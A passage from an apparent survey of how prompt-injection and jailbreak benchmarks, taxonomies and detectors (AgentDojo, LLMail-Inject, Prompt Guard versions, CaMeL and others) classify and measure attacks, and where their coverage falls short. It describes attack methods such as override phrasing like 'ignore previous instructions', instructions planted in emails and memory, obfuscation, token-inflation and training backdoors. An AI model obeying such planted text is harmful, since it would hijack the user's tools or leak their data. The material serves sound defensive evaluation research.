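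Agent Security Bench covers both typed and planted attacks. Damianakis and Psounis count 2,000 attack templates in it, each combining one of five standard wordings with the name of one of 400 tools. In one wording, the attacker tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and use the named tool for the attacker's task.

LLMail-Inject is a dataset of texts that contestants submitted in a public competition to hijack a simulated email assistant. It includes submissions whether or not they worked. Of the 148,514 distinct submissions that Damianakis and Psounis collected, 1.4% achieved the attacker's objective.

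| Benchmark | What gets an attack in | Main basis of the rule | Closest test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | It aims at one of 510 listed behaviors | Goal | A |
| JailbreakBench | It aims at one of 100 listed behaviors | Goal | A |
| InjecAgent | It arrives in a tool's output and orders a harmful action or a theft of data | Channel, then goal | C |
| AgentDojo | It is a task planted in data that the agent reads | Channel | C |
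| Agent Security Bench | It orders the agent to use a tool for the attacker, by either channel | Mechanism | C, plus typed versions |
| LLMail-Inject | A contestant sent it to the email assistant | Channel and intent | C |

Case B fails HarmBench's rule because a discount isn't harmful, and it fails the rules of InjecAgent, AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject because the attacker is the user. The typed attacks that Perez and Ribeiro tested in 2022 are closer to Case B because they also overrode an application's instructions.

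### Pooled collections

Researchers have also merged many datasets into large pools, such as JailbreakDB by Hong and colleagues. PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis built from 20 public datasets of prompt injections, is about the same size, with 444,498 attack instructions. It leaves out plain lists of toxic requests because these have no application instructions to override.

Damianakis and Psounis apply that boundary to whole datasets, not single records, so some jailbreaks remain in the data. Agent-SafetyBench, a different benchmark from Agent Security Bench, contributes 24 templates, 20 of which attack a model's safety training and are therefore jailbreaks under the PIAtlas definition. Together, the 24 templates cover all six PIAtlas classes of attack text, but the four that are injections cover only one.

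PICorpus is also less varied than its headline size suggests. Its 20 datasets contained 868,374 records, 48.8% of which were exact duplicates. The TaskTracker family shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. About 94% of what remains comes from public games and competitions, and some of those entries aren't attacks. AgentDojo supplies 46 instructions and InjecAgent 62, so a random sample of PICorpus would test an agent mostly on contest entries.

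### Targets and defenses

Three audits published in 2026 try to measure what benchmarks leave out. Iyer and colleagues use their grid of six techniques and four targets, with the targets adapted from STRIDE, a standard list of software threats. Each technique column corresponds to a defense that the attack gets past. Overriding instructions gets past the model's ranking of instructions, persuasion gets past safety training, and obfuscation gets past input filters. Images and audio get past safety measures built for text, and outside text crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources. The last column covers attacks on the model's internals.

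To place a benchmark, each of its attack methods is matched to one of the taxonomy's 507 end points (attack types), and each end point belongs to a cell. A cell counts as fully covered if the benchmark has at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it has one to four methods. The agent benchmarks don't use named methods, so their cells are assigned from the channel and the attacker's goal. The numbers below are the attack types in each cell.

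| Target | Override instructions | Persuade | Obfuscate | Images and audio | Outside text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | 78, HarmBench (partly) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
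| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and three other benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, add none. Those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types, so the coverage figure depends on whether one counts cells or attack types.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure. They argue that a company worried about runaway computing costs gains nothing from a benchmark with a hundred kinds of jailbreak, and that a cell may have few attack types because researchers have neglected it. That's reasonable, but counting cells gives the single known way to disrupt a service through obfuscation the same weight as the 125 ways to get past safety training through obfuscation. Neither figure reflects how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. Both also depend on a generous reading of HarmBench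 that counts partly covered cells. Without those cells, coverage falls to 4 of 24 cells and about 55% of attack types.

The table's cell for stealing information through outside text contains no attack types, and Iyer and colleagues describe it as a gap in the literature. But 544 of InjecAgent's cases are attempts to steal data this way, and AgentDojo has some too. Such attacks were probably counted as hijacking when the papers were classified, while the benchmarks were classified by the attacker's goal. This doesn't change the count of 6, but it means the two halves of the audit apply the grid differently.

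HarmBench shares no cells with InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but those two agent benchmarks share both of their cells. The paper's statement that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells is therefore only partly true.

The most convincing gap is the bottom row. Published attacks have made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens (word fragments) while their answers stayed correct. A benchmark that checks only the answer would miss such an attack. Detecting it would require recording token counts, response times and costs, which none of the six audited benchmarks does. The gap in the column for model internals is less convincing for commercial chatbots, because most of those attacks need access that the chatbots' users don't have, but it is real for openly released models. On one shared list of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 69% of the time, while an attack that suppresses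 refusal words in the model's output probabilities succeeded 96% of the time.

The audit covers six benchmarks, so other benchmarks may test the cells it leaves empty. For example, none of the six falls in the cell for stealing information by overriding instructions, but the prompt-leaking attacks of Perez and Ribeiro seem to belong there.

### Harmful requests hidden in documents

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) released TaskTracker, a dataset that includes attacks in which text from an outside source tries to get a model past its safety training and make it produce harmful content. Two years later, Iyer and colleagues wrote that no benchmark tests whether such attacks work.

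Each TaskTracker example pairs a user's question with a passage of ordinary text, and in the attack examples the passage also contains a hidden second task. In the test data, the hidden tasks include harmful questions from two safety datasets and ready-made jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench. Abdelnabi and colleagues count all of these as prompt injections because they appear in outside data. By their definition, a model fails if it follows any instruction in that data, even a harmless one.

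TaskTracker's main score measures detection. A small classifier compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after it reads a passage to predict whether the passage contained a hidden task. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that whether the jailbreaks elicit harmful answers is a separate question. They did run the attacks and had GPT-4 judge whether the models carried out the hidden tasks. Using those judgments, they found that detection mostly didn't depend on whether the attack succeeded.

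So the claim is correct only if a benchmark must score the harmful answer, not just include the attack. An empty cell overstates the difference, because someone could run TaskTracker's harmful examples through a model and grade the replies with a classifier like HarmBench's.

The result might still understate the risk. The JailbreakBench prompts were written for a user to type, and some contain long persona descriptions that aren't clearly instructions. For some models, they produced a weaker sign of a hidden task than short commands did. An attacker writing text to place in a document would probably write something different.

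### How attackers build the text

In their audit, Damianakis and Psounis sorted attacks into the six PIAtlas classes by wording alone, regardless of the attacker's goal or the channel. A language model labeled 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks with every class that applied, and had to quote the words that justified each label. One of the two authors labeled 300 records, including some from LLMail-Inject, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 97.7% of its yes-or-no decisions about whether a class applied.

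In this audit, a benchmark covers a class if at least 5% of its templates belong to that class. Nearly all templates manipulate the instruction, so the table gives percentages only for the other five classes.

| Source | Templates | Fake source | Obfuscation | Reason to comply | Role or scenario | Forced response | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
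| InjecAgent | 105 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| TaskTracker | 730 | 23 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 of 6 |
| PIArena | 495 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 5 of 6 |
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 of 6 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 of 6 |

The agent benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defenses cover two to four classes. None of these benchmarks has a template that relies on a role or a fictional scenario, the technique in case A. AgentDojo therefore doesn't test whether an agent would resist a planted document that assigns it a new persona.

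Agent Security Bench is the largest source in the table but ties for covering the fewest attack classes. AgentDojo counts as covering obfuscation because three of its 36 templates (8%) use it, which is above the 5% threshold. With a 10% threshold, AgentDojo would drop to three classes.

### What attackers write against a live defense

The thirteen benchmarks are curated, meaning that their designers chose or generated the attack texts. The contestants in LLMail-Inject were adaptive attackers, who could see how a defended email assistant responded and then try again. The defenses included classifiers for malicious prompts, marking of outside text, detection of task drift and a language model as judge.

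Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,000 of the contest templates with the same classes. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of them, compared with 5% of the curated templates. Faked sources appeared in 76%, compared with 35%, and reasons to comply in 67%, compared with 29%. Roles and scenarios were less common in the contest templates (4%) than in the curated ones (14%). The contestants also combined techniques more often. Only 4% of their templates belonged to a single class, compared with 38% of the curated ones.

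Labeling errors explain little of this. When Damianakis and Psounis used the human labels to correct the shares, obfuscation came to 63.2% and 4.6%, with the lower figure for the curated templates. That figure is partly due to Agent Security Bench, which supplies 43% of the curated templates and contains almost no obfuscation, but excluding it raises the curated share to only about 9%.

The sample is a bigger problem. The labeled templates come from the first 66,723 of 127,376 submissions in the contest's first phase. That portion includes every submission that got the assistant to call its email function, so it overrepresents attacks that at least partly worked. The templates also all come from one contest with one kind of assistant. Several of the defenses inspected text, which gave attackers a reason to disguise theirs. Different defenses might have led them to other techniques.

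Attacks on real products follow yet another pattern. Among thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in one, plus a documented variant of another. All thirteen manipulated the instruction directly in some way, and much of the cleverness lay in how the text was delivered or hidden. They warn that the set is small and leans toward systems connected to tools. Even so, the contest's 69% is not a reliable forecast of what attackers will do in general. The contest does show that people who face a text-based defense write quite different attacks from the ones that benchmark designers choose.

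### The attack in its context

A scheme based only on the attacker's words can't determine whether a sentence is an attack. Suppose a document ends with an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should treat the instruction as content, but if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions, it is a legitimate order.

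*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies each indirect injection together with the user's task and the system under attack. It uses nine binary properties and includes a property only if changing its value affects which defenses would work.

| Property | Usual value | Value treated as rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Untrusted under the system's policy | Trusted under that policy |
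| Number of pieces | One | Several that work together |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | A person can read it once exposed | It needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Acts without one | Acts only if a condition holds |
| Agent's stored state | Unchanged | Altered for later tasks |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
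| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well |

Case C, the email that tells an assistant to forward a file, mostly has the usual values. Case D differs because it alters the agent's memory.

The scheme was applied to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject. Its nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. One such combination is an attack that is both hidden and conditional. The benchmarks miss 19 of the 144 combinations, or 13%. They miss 15 of the 36 combinations in which both values are the rarer ones, but only 4 of the other 108.

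The 13% gap matters more than its size suggests because the test is easy to pass. A combination counts as covered if it occurs anywhere in any of the nine benchmarks. In principle, six attacks with well-chosen properties could cover all 144 pairwise combinations. Even benchmarks that covered every pair could miss most of the 512 possible combinations of all nine properties.

The labels behind the count rest on uneven evidence. Chang and colleagues individually labeled the 95 attacks in a benchmark called IPIArena. For LLMail-Inject, which they count as 208,095 distinct attacks, they labeled only the competition's four scenarios. Those labels capture what the contestants were meant to achieve, but not how widely the wording of their emails varied. AgentPI's full data isn't public, so they labeled it from the description in a paper. AgentDojo and IPIArena don't specify which sources their agents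 trust, so that property is unknown for both.

Chang and colleagues disagree with the PIAtlas audit about the importance of encoded attacks. They consider a shortage of these attacks a minor gap, since anyone can encode an existing attack. They consider the lack of conditional attacks, attacks on stored state and attacks in several pieces more serious, because testers would have to redesign the benchmark or the agent's environment to include them. In the PIAtlas audit, Damianakis and Psounis found that contest and curated data differed most in obfuscation. The two positions are partly compatible, since a gap that is easy to fill can still make a benchmark unrealistic until someone fills it. PIAtlas also defines obfuscation more broadly, to include rewording an instruction in language that anyone could read.

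### Three verdicts on AgentDojo

AgentDojo appears in all three audits, so it shows how much a verdict on coverage depends on the taxonomy.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Verdict on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 629 test cases, placed by channel and goal | 2 of 24 cells |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 36 templates, labeled by wording | 4 of 6 classes |
| Chang and colleagues | 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal | Varied in topic and intended effect; unknown for trust in the source; no overall score |

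AgentDojo covers 8% of one scheme and 67% of another. Auditors also disagree on its size, giving figures of 36, 629 and 949. The difference between 629 and 949 may come from different versions of the benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis get 36 because they count only templates, each of which can carry many different requests.

What would happen if AgentDojo's designers added new attacks? No one has run this exercise, so the answers below are inferences from each audit's rules.

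| Addition to AgentDojo | Iyer and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that gives the agent a persona | No change | Rises from 4 to 5 classes | No change |
| Planted text that asks for harmful content | Rises from 2 to 3 cells | No change | No change |
| Planted text that saves a rule in memory | No change | No change | Adds a rarer value |

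A designer could make any one of these changes and see an improvement in only one audit. Damianakis and Psounis treat memory as another channel and exclude the request itself from the wording they classify. Iyer and colleagues put an attack on an agent through outside text in the same column regardless of its wording.

All three audits find that AgentDojo is narrower than the phrase "prompt injection" suggests. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any benchmark has gaps if the taxonomy is detailed enough. A gap matters when the missing attacks produce different results from those already in the benchmark. Attacks that inflate token use meet this condition, since existing scores don't measure them. There is also some evidence that the gaps found with Chang and colleagues' scheme matter. They rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases to have rarer properties, and some of the rewritten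 cases succeeded, though none of the originals had.

### Newer benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have begun to fill the gaps, usually one at a time. Several of them specialize in a property that the general benchmarks neglect:

- WASP includes instructions hidden in a web page's code, which the agent reads but the user doesn't see.
- AgentPI has attacks that stay on the user's topic and change only the content of an answer or action.
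- DualView follows malicious text into sources that the system trusts.
- StepJack splits an attack among several pieces of content that have no effect separately.
- Sleeper Memory tests attacks that write to an agent's memory.
- Trojan Hippo tests memory attacks that stay dormant until the user makes a related request in a later session.

IPIArena is broader and draws on a public competition with 41 scenarios, including coding and controlling a computer. Two more recent benchmarks add some of the missing classes of wording. In BrowseSafe, 51% of templates use roles and scenarios, and in PIArena, 57% force the form of the response. AgentDyn, another 2026 benchmark for agents, covers the same four classes of wording as AgentDojo.

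Many combinations remain untested because the benchmarks are specialized. Someone building a benchmark for hidden text has little reason to make the text conditional as well. Some of the benchmarks are also very small. Trojan Hippo, for example, contributes only five distinct attacks to the audit. If a single example is enough for an attack type to count as tested, five attacks can meet that standard without showing much about how well a defense handles the type.

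### Poisoning and backdoors

None of the three audits covers case F, in which planted training examples teach a model to react to a phrase. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on training in the papers they reviewed, but left them out of the grid because they considered the attacker fundamentally different. Damianakis and Psounis classify text that a model reads after training. Chang and colleagues cover only indirect injection.

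Some forms of case E are also missing. The nine properties describe an injected instruction, so they don't apply to a planted document that contains a false statement but no instruction. Such a document isn't a prompt injection under the PIAtlas definition either, unless the model treats the statement as an instruction.

The audits do include poisoning in the wider sense, where attackers tamper with what an agent stores. Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo both test this, and case D would fit in either. Trojan Hippo's attacks also behave like backdoors, since they wait for a trigger. It could count as a backdoor benchmark under definitions based on the trigger, but not under those that require a change to the model's weights. A company asking whether its assistant has been tested against backdoors could therefore get a yes or a no based on the same benchmark.

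For attacks on training, the closest thing to a common standard in the surveys above is the set of metrics that Fendley and colleagues proposed, which includes persistence after further training. The metrics define how to score an attack, but they don't come with a fixed collection of attacks to run. Such a collection would have to include poisoned datasets or already poisoned models, not just prompts. It would also need to include the triggers, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see only normal behavior. The list of 414 attack types that Iyer and colleagues released with their data would be a place to start.

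## Do claims about defenses depend on how attacks are classified?

Anyone who builds a detector has to decide which texts count as attacks before training or scoring it. Meta has made that decision twice for its detector Prompt Guard and reached a different answer the second time.

### Prompt Guard's two sets of labels

According to its model card, version 1 of Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (July 2024) assigns text one of three labels. *Injection* covers "out of place" instructions directed at an LLM, such as a request on a website that the LLM recommend one product over all others. *Jailbreak* covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the LLM's conditioning, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. Everything else is *benign*. An injection that uses jailbreak wording is labeled *jailbreak*.

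Meta separated jailbreaks from prompt injections for a practical reason. It advised developers to block only jailbreaks in user input, since users need some freedom to give instructions. It advised blocking both in third-party content, where instructions are unexpected and can do the most harm.

Version 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label, which was meant to catch text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, because this aim was "too broad to be useful".

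Version 2's "malicious" label is therefore close to version 1's "jailbreak" label, and narrower than version 1's two attack labels combined. The line recommending a product is an injection in version 1 but benign under Meta's new definition, because it doesn't explicitly override any instructions. The email in case C, which asks an assistant to forward a file, is also benign under the new definition unless it also tells the assistant to disregard its instructions. The detector may still flag such texts, since Meta trained it on both injection and jailbreak datasets.

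Meta nevertheless advertises version 2 as detecting both kinds of attack. Its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, calls the change of labels a "simplification" and the new version a drop-in replacement "for all use cases". But a developer who followed Meta's advice to screen web pages with the injection label has no equivalent setting after switching.

The two model cards report these results:

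| Test | Version 1 | Version 2, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from an unfamiliar dataset | 97.5% caught, 3.9% of benign text flagged | Not reported |
| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval | 71.4% caught, 1.0% of benign text flagged | Not reported |
| Meta's private jailbreak benchmark, with 1% of benign text flagged | 21.2% caught | 97.5% caught |
| AgentDojo, at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% of attacks prevented | 81.2% of attacks prevented |

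Both versions have a figure of 97.5%, but the figures come from different tests with different false-alarm rates. Only the last two rows compare the versions directly, and they show version 2 doing better. The CyberSecEval result is weak evidence about version 2, because Meta counted an injection as caught if version 1 gave it either attack label.

Under most of the surveys above, the AgentDojo attacks would count as indirect injections, yet Meta cites the AgentDojo result as evidence of "high-precision jailbreak detection". Both versions of Prompt Guard are still available, and Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists about 4.5 million downloads for version 1, so a result for "Prompt Guard" is hard to interpret without a version number.

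### One detector, three scores

An invented example shows how much the definition of an attack can change a score. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are jailbreaks, 100 are planted instructions and 800 are benign. It flags 90 of the jailbreaks, 20 of the planted instructions and 40 of the benign inputs. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

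| What counts as an attack | Recall | Precision | Non-attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks only | 90% (90 of 100) | 60% (90 of 150) | 6.7% (60 of 900) |
| Planted instructions only | 20% (20 of 100) | 13% (20 of 150) | 14.4% (130 of 900) |
| Both | 55% (110 of 200) | 73% (110 of 150) | 5.0% (40 of 800) |

The detector made the same decisions in each row. The combined recall also depends on the mix of attacks. With 180 jailbreaks and 20 planted instructions it would be 83%, and with the numbers reversed it would be 27%.

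Testers also have to decide what to do with attacks outside their definition. The first row counts flagged planted instructions as false alarms. Removing planted instructions from the data instead would raise precision for jailbreaks from 60% to 69% (90 of 130).

### Real detectors show similar gaps

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors on several kinds of attack without adjusting them in between. Biswas set each detector's score threshold for flagging text to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for the other datasets.

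The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 30% of 869 attacks overall, but that figure describes none of the four groups of attacks well. The model missed 1% of 396 jailbreaks and 53% of 263 injections typed as standalone prompts. Among instructions planted in emails and tables, it missed 22% of those carrying scams or misinformation and 69% of those asking for a different form of answer, such as emoji or another language.

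Part of this gap comes from the threshold. At the same setting, the detector flagged 17% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak dataset, so it caught more jailbreaks partly by flagging more prompts overall. The AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random benign text, doesn't depend on the threshold. It was 0.99 for jailbreaks and 0.63 for the planted instructions that changed the answer's form. Guessing would give 0.5.

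Whether the 69% are errors depends on how an attack is defined. An instruction to reply in emoji needn't explicitly override anything, so by Meta's definition the detector may be right to let it through. Biswas counts it as an attack but excludes planted requests for ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to ignore them. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in outside data as an attack, so they would include those requests too.

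The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed can still work, whatever Meta meant by "malicious". Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small open models with no other defense, and the emoji instructions worked every time. On the larger model, attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those it caught. A company that relied on the detector to protect such a model would have been exposed.

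*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports detection rates for several released detectors on 18 datasets. Meta's Llama Guard screens for harmful content, while ProtectAI and Deepset offer detectors built for prompt injection.

| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Attempts to extract a password | Benign text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
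| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

Deepset's detector catches nearly all attacks because it flags nearly every prompt. Llama Guard and ProtectAI have similar rates of false alarms, and which one catches more jailbreaks depends on whether plain harmful requests count as jailbreaks. If they don't, ProtectAI leads by 74% to 29%. If they do, Llama Guard would lead by 63% to 37% on a test set with equal numbers of plain and disguised requests. ProtectAI would still lead on Fomin's own collection, where disguised requests outnumber plain ones by about three to one.

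Prompt Guard 2 caught 99% of jailbreaks in Biswas's test and under half in Fomin's. The tests used different jailbreak datasets, and Biswas's threshold made the detector far more sensitive. The effect of the threshold is easier to see on NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (Li, 2024) introduced to test for false alarms. Its 339 prompts are benign but full of words common in attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% of them at Biswas's threshold, while Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* reports 3% at the default threshold.

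### Datasets change category between studies

Researchers who test detectors usually take their attacks from public datasets, and they don't agree on what those datasets contain.

| Dataset | How Fomin classifies it | How others use or name it |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreak test data in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | The same, and a "jailbreak-oriented" test for Akinrele and Gowda |
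| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-playing | A standard test of injection for Akinrele and Gowda |
| deepset | Mixed, including political bias and overrides | Direct injection for Biswas |
| yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | Its creator's title is "prompt_injections" |

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests whether jailbreak detectors still work on unfamiliar sources. The training data comes from four collections, including GPT-Fuzzer and prompts gathered "in the wild", and the test data from five others, including AdvBench and HarmBench. If Fomin's classification is right, the test changes the kind of text as well as its source, because the detector learns partly from disguised requests and is then tested on undisguised ones. A poor result could mean that the detector generalizes badly, or that it learned to detect disguises, which the test requests lack.

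In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, moved detectors between several settings. They trained on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, repeated the training with three random splits of the data, and tested on these sources and on three unfamiliar sets:

- 768 prompts, half from HarmBench and half harmless instructions
- 678 prompts, half from an injection dataset called r1char9 and half from NotInject
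- 3,986 prompts from Qualifire, half of them attacks

They scored each detector by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for attacks with the F1 for benign text. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench set | NotInject set | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
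| DeBERTa, a similar model | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Weighted word and phrase counts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Sentence meaning plus handwritten rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Each method in the table scores highest in one column, with DeBERTa barely ahead of RoBERTa on the HarmBench set. Simple word counts rank first on the NotInject set and last of the four on the HarmBench set. The ranking also changes with the tolerance for false alarms. When false alarms are limited to 1% of benign prompts, DeBERTa catches 35% of attacks on the NotInject set and word counts catch 23%.

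Although the paper is about prompt injection, detectors score higher on the HarmBench set by flagging plain harmful requests. Damianakis and Psounis's definition of injection excludes such requests, so a detector that applied it perfectly would flag none of them and score 0.33, well below all four detectors in the table.

However, a clearer label wouldn't make all the results agree. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a product that uses ProtectAI's classifier. It scored 0.45 on NotInject and 0.72 on Qualifire, both of which they treat as tests of injection. Only NotInject has benign prompts chosen to look like attacks, so even a precise definition of injection would leave much of the difference unexplained.

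### How much do the categories explain?

Fomin's experiments suggest that categories are often a poor guide to a detector's performance, because a detector that works on one dataset may not work on others in the same category. Fomin trained classifiers on an LLM's internal activations, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. The average AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test data came from the same datasets.

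The classifier's results varied more within categories than between them. It detected 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, and 99% of the planted instructions in InjecAgent but 63% of those in BIPIA. Fomin attributes much of this variation to formatting, style and structure. A second classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 97% accuracy, so a detector can learn to recognize a dataset instead of an attack.

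Fomin then left out whole categories from training instead of single datasets. Accuracy on plain harmful requests dropped from 71% to 45%, but accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections dropped by only about one percentage point. Training on other data from the same category therefore helped a lot with harmful requests but hardly at all with jailbreaks or indirect injections. The test is weaker for jailbreaks because some mixed datasets that contain them probably stayed in the training data.

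Biswas's work tests one property, the channel, more directly by putting the same instructions into different surroundings. ProtectAI's detector gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. Text length doesn't explain the drop, because the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around the instruction but 0.60 with meaningless filler of the same length. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in both positions and reacted more to harmful wording.

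The property that predicts a missed attack thus depends on the detector. ProtectAI's failures depend partly on whether the text was typed or planted. For Prompt Guard 2, whether the words themselves sound harmful matters more. Sorting results by only one of these properties could therefore obscure one detector's weakness.

### Forty attacks, rewritten

Chang and colleagues varied the attacks' properties and kept the defenses the same. They took all 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace set, which simulates office work, and paired each with one randomly chosen attack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the 40 attacks succeeded, with or without a defense, and the undefended agent completed every user task.

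They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, write a variant of each case with three of its nine properties changed. In the variants, the planted instruction takes effect only under a stated condition, stays on the user's topic, and alters the content of an action or answer without changing which actions the agent takes.

| Defense | How it works | Successful attacks out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 (17.5%) |
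| CaMeL | Separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, and restricts tool calls | 1 (2.5%) |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behavior with and without the user's task | 8 (20%) |
| DeBERTa detector | Classifies text with a small model | 3 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor | Uses an LLM to find and remove planted instructions | 3 (7.5%) |
| SecAlign-70B | A separate model, trained to resist injection | 7 (17.5%) |

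Each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so MELON's result is indistinguishable from using no defense. MELON plausibly fails because an instruction that depends on the user's request may do nothing when MELON hides that request, which leaves no suspicious behavior to detect.

The defenses also differed in *utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor each let three attacks through, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with the DeBERTa detector and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL let the fewest attacks through, so a ranking by attack success alone would put it first, even though the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with it.

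The experiment shows that a score of zero on the original attacks didn't carry over to attacks with other properties. It doesn't show which property was responsible, since all three changed together. The original score is also uncertain, because zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Chang and colleagues also introduced a selection effect by choosing GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it did perfectly on the original cases. It could only match that result or do worse on the new ones. The generator could edit the user's task as well as the attack. Rewriting the same 40 cases without changing their properties would show how much of the increase came from the rewriting itself.

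### Defenses built into the model

StruQ and SecAlign train the protected model instead of screening its input. Both use example attacks for training and evaluation. If the training and evaluation attacks rely on the same few wordings, a low attack success rate mainly shows that the model has learned to resist those wordings.

A taxonomy can make the test of a defense look broader than it is. Agent Security Bench, for example, uses the same five wordings for direct (typed) and indirect (planted) injection. A paper could therefore claim that its defense covers both types after testing it against only five ways of phrasing an attack. Sorting the same tests by wording would make the repetition obvious.

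SecAlign-70B resisted all 40 original attacks but failed against seven of the variants, which is consistent with this worry. But this doesn't establish that repeated wordings are the cause. The undefended GPT-5.6-Luna failed just as often, so the variants may be harder for any model to resist. The tie also doesn't show that SecAlign's training had no effect, because the tests didn't include the same 70B model without that training.

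Damianakis and Psounis also mention that attackers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through repeated trial and reward, to find text that defeats trained-in defenses. Such attacks may succeed even when their wording fits a familiar category, so covering every category in a taxonomy wouldn't guarantee robustness against them.

### Can a defense claim a narrow scope?

A developer could fairly reply that no defense has to stop every attack, and in some cases a narrow scope is part of what makes a defense work. Chang and colleagues describe a defense that tracks information from untrusted sources and limits what that information can influence. If an attack saves a rule in the agent's memory, as in case D, the agent may later read that rule as trusted guidance. They don't consider this a flaw in the defense, which was never meant to control memory, but they argue that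 a general claim of resistance to prompt injection would hide the gap.

They ask developers to state which kinds of attack they tested, which ones the defense is designed to stop, and which are out of scope. The first two can differ because a detector may catch attacks it wasn't designed to stop, and a system may be designed to stop attacks that nobody has tested it against. Damianakis and Psounis similarly note that the strongest guarantees from system design cover attacks on an agent's control and data flow but leave the model as likely as before to confuse instructions with data.

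A defense's stated scope is useful only if users can tell what falls inside it. An operator can apply "instructions from senders outside the company" by checking where an email came from. Meta's description of Prompt Guard 2 as focused on "explicit, known attack patterns" is harder to apply, because an operator can't work out in advance which attacks count as explicit and known. When the detector misses an attack, Meta can always reply that the attack wasn't explicit or wasn't known.

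The scope also has to appear wherever the claim does. From Meta's definition of "malicious", a company with the email assistant from cases C and D would learn that it needs another defense to stop polite, on-topic instructions from strangers. From the statement on the same page that version 2 detects prompt injection, the company would conclude that it needs no other defense.

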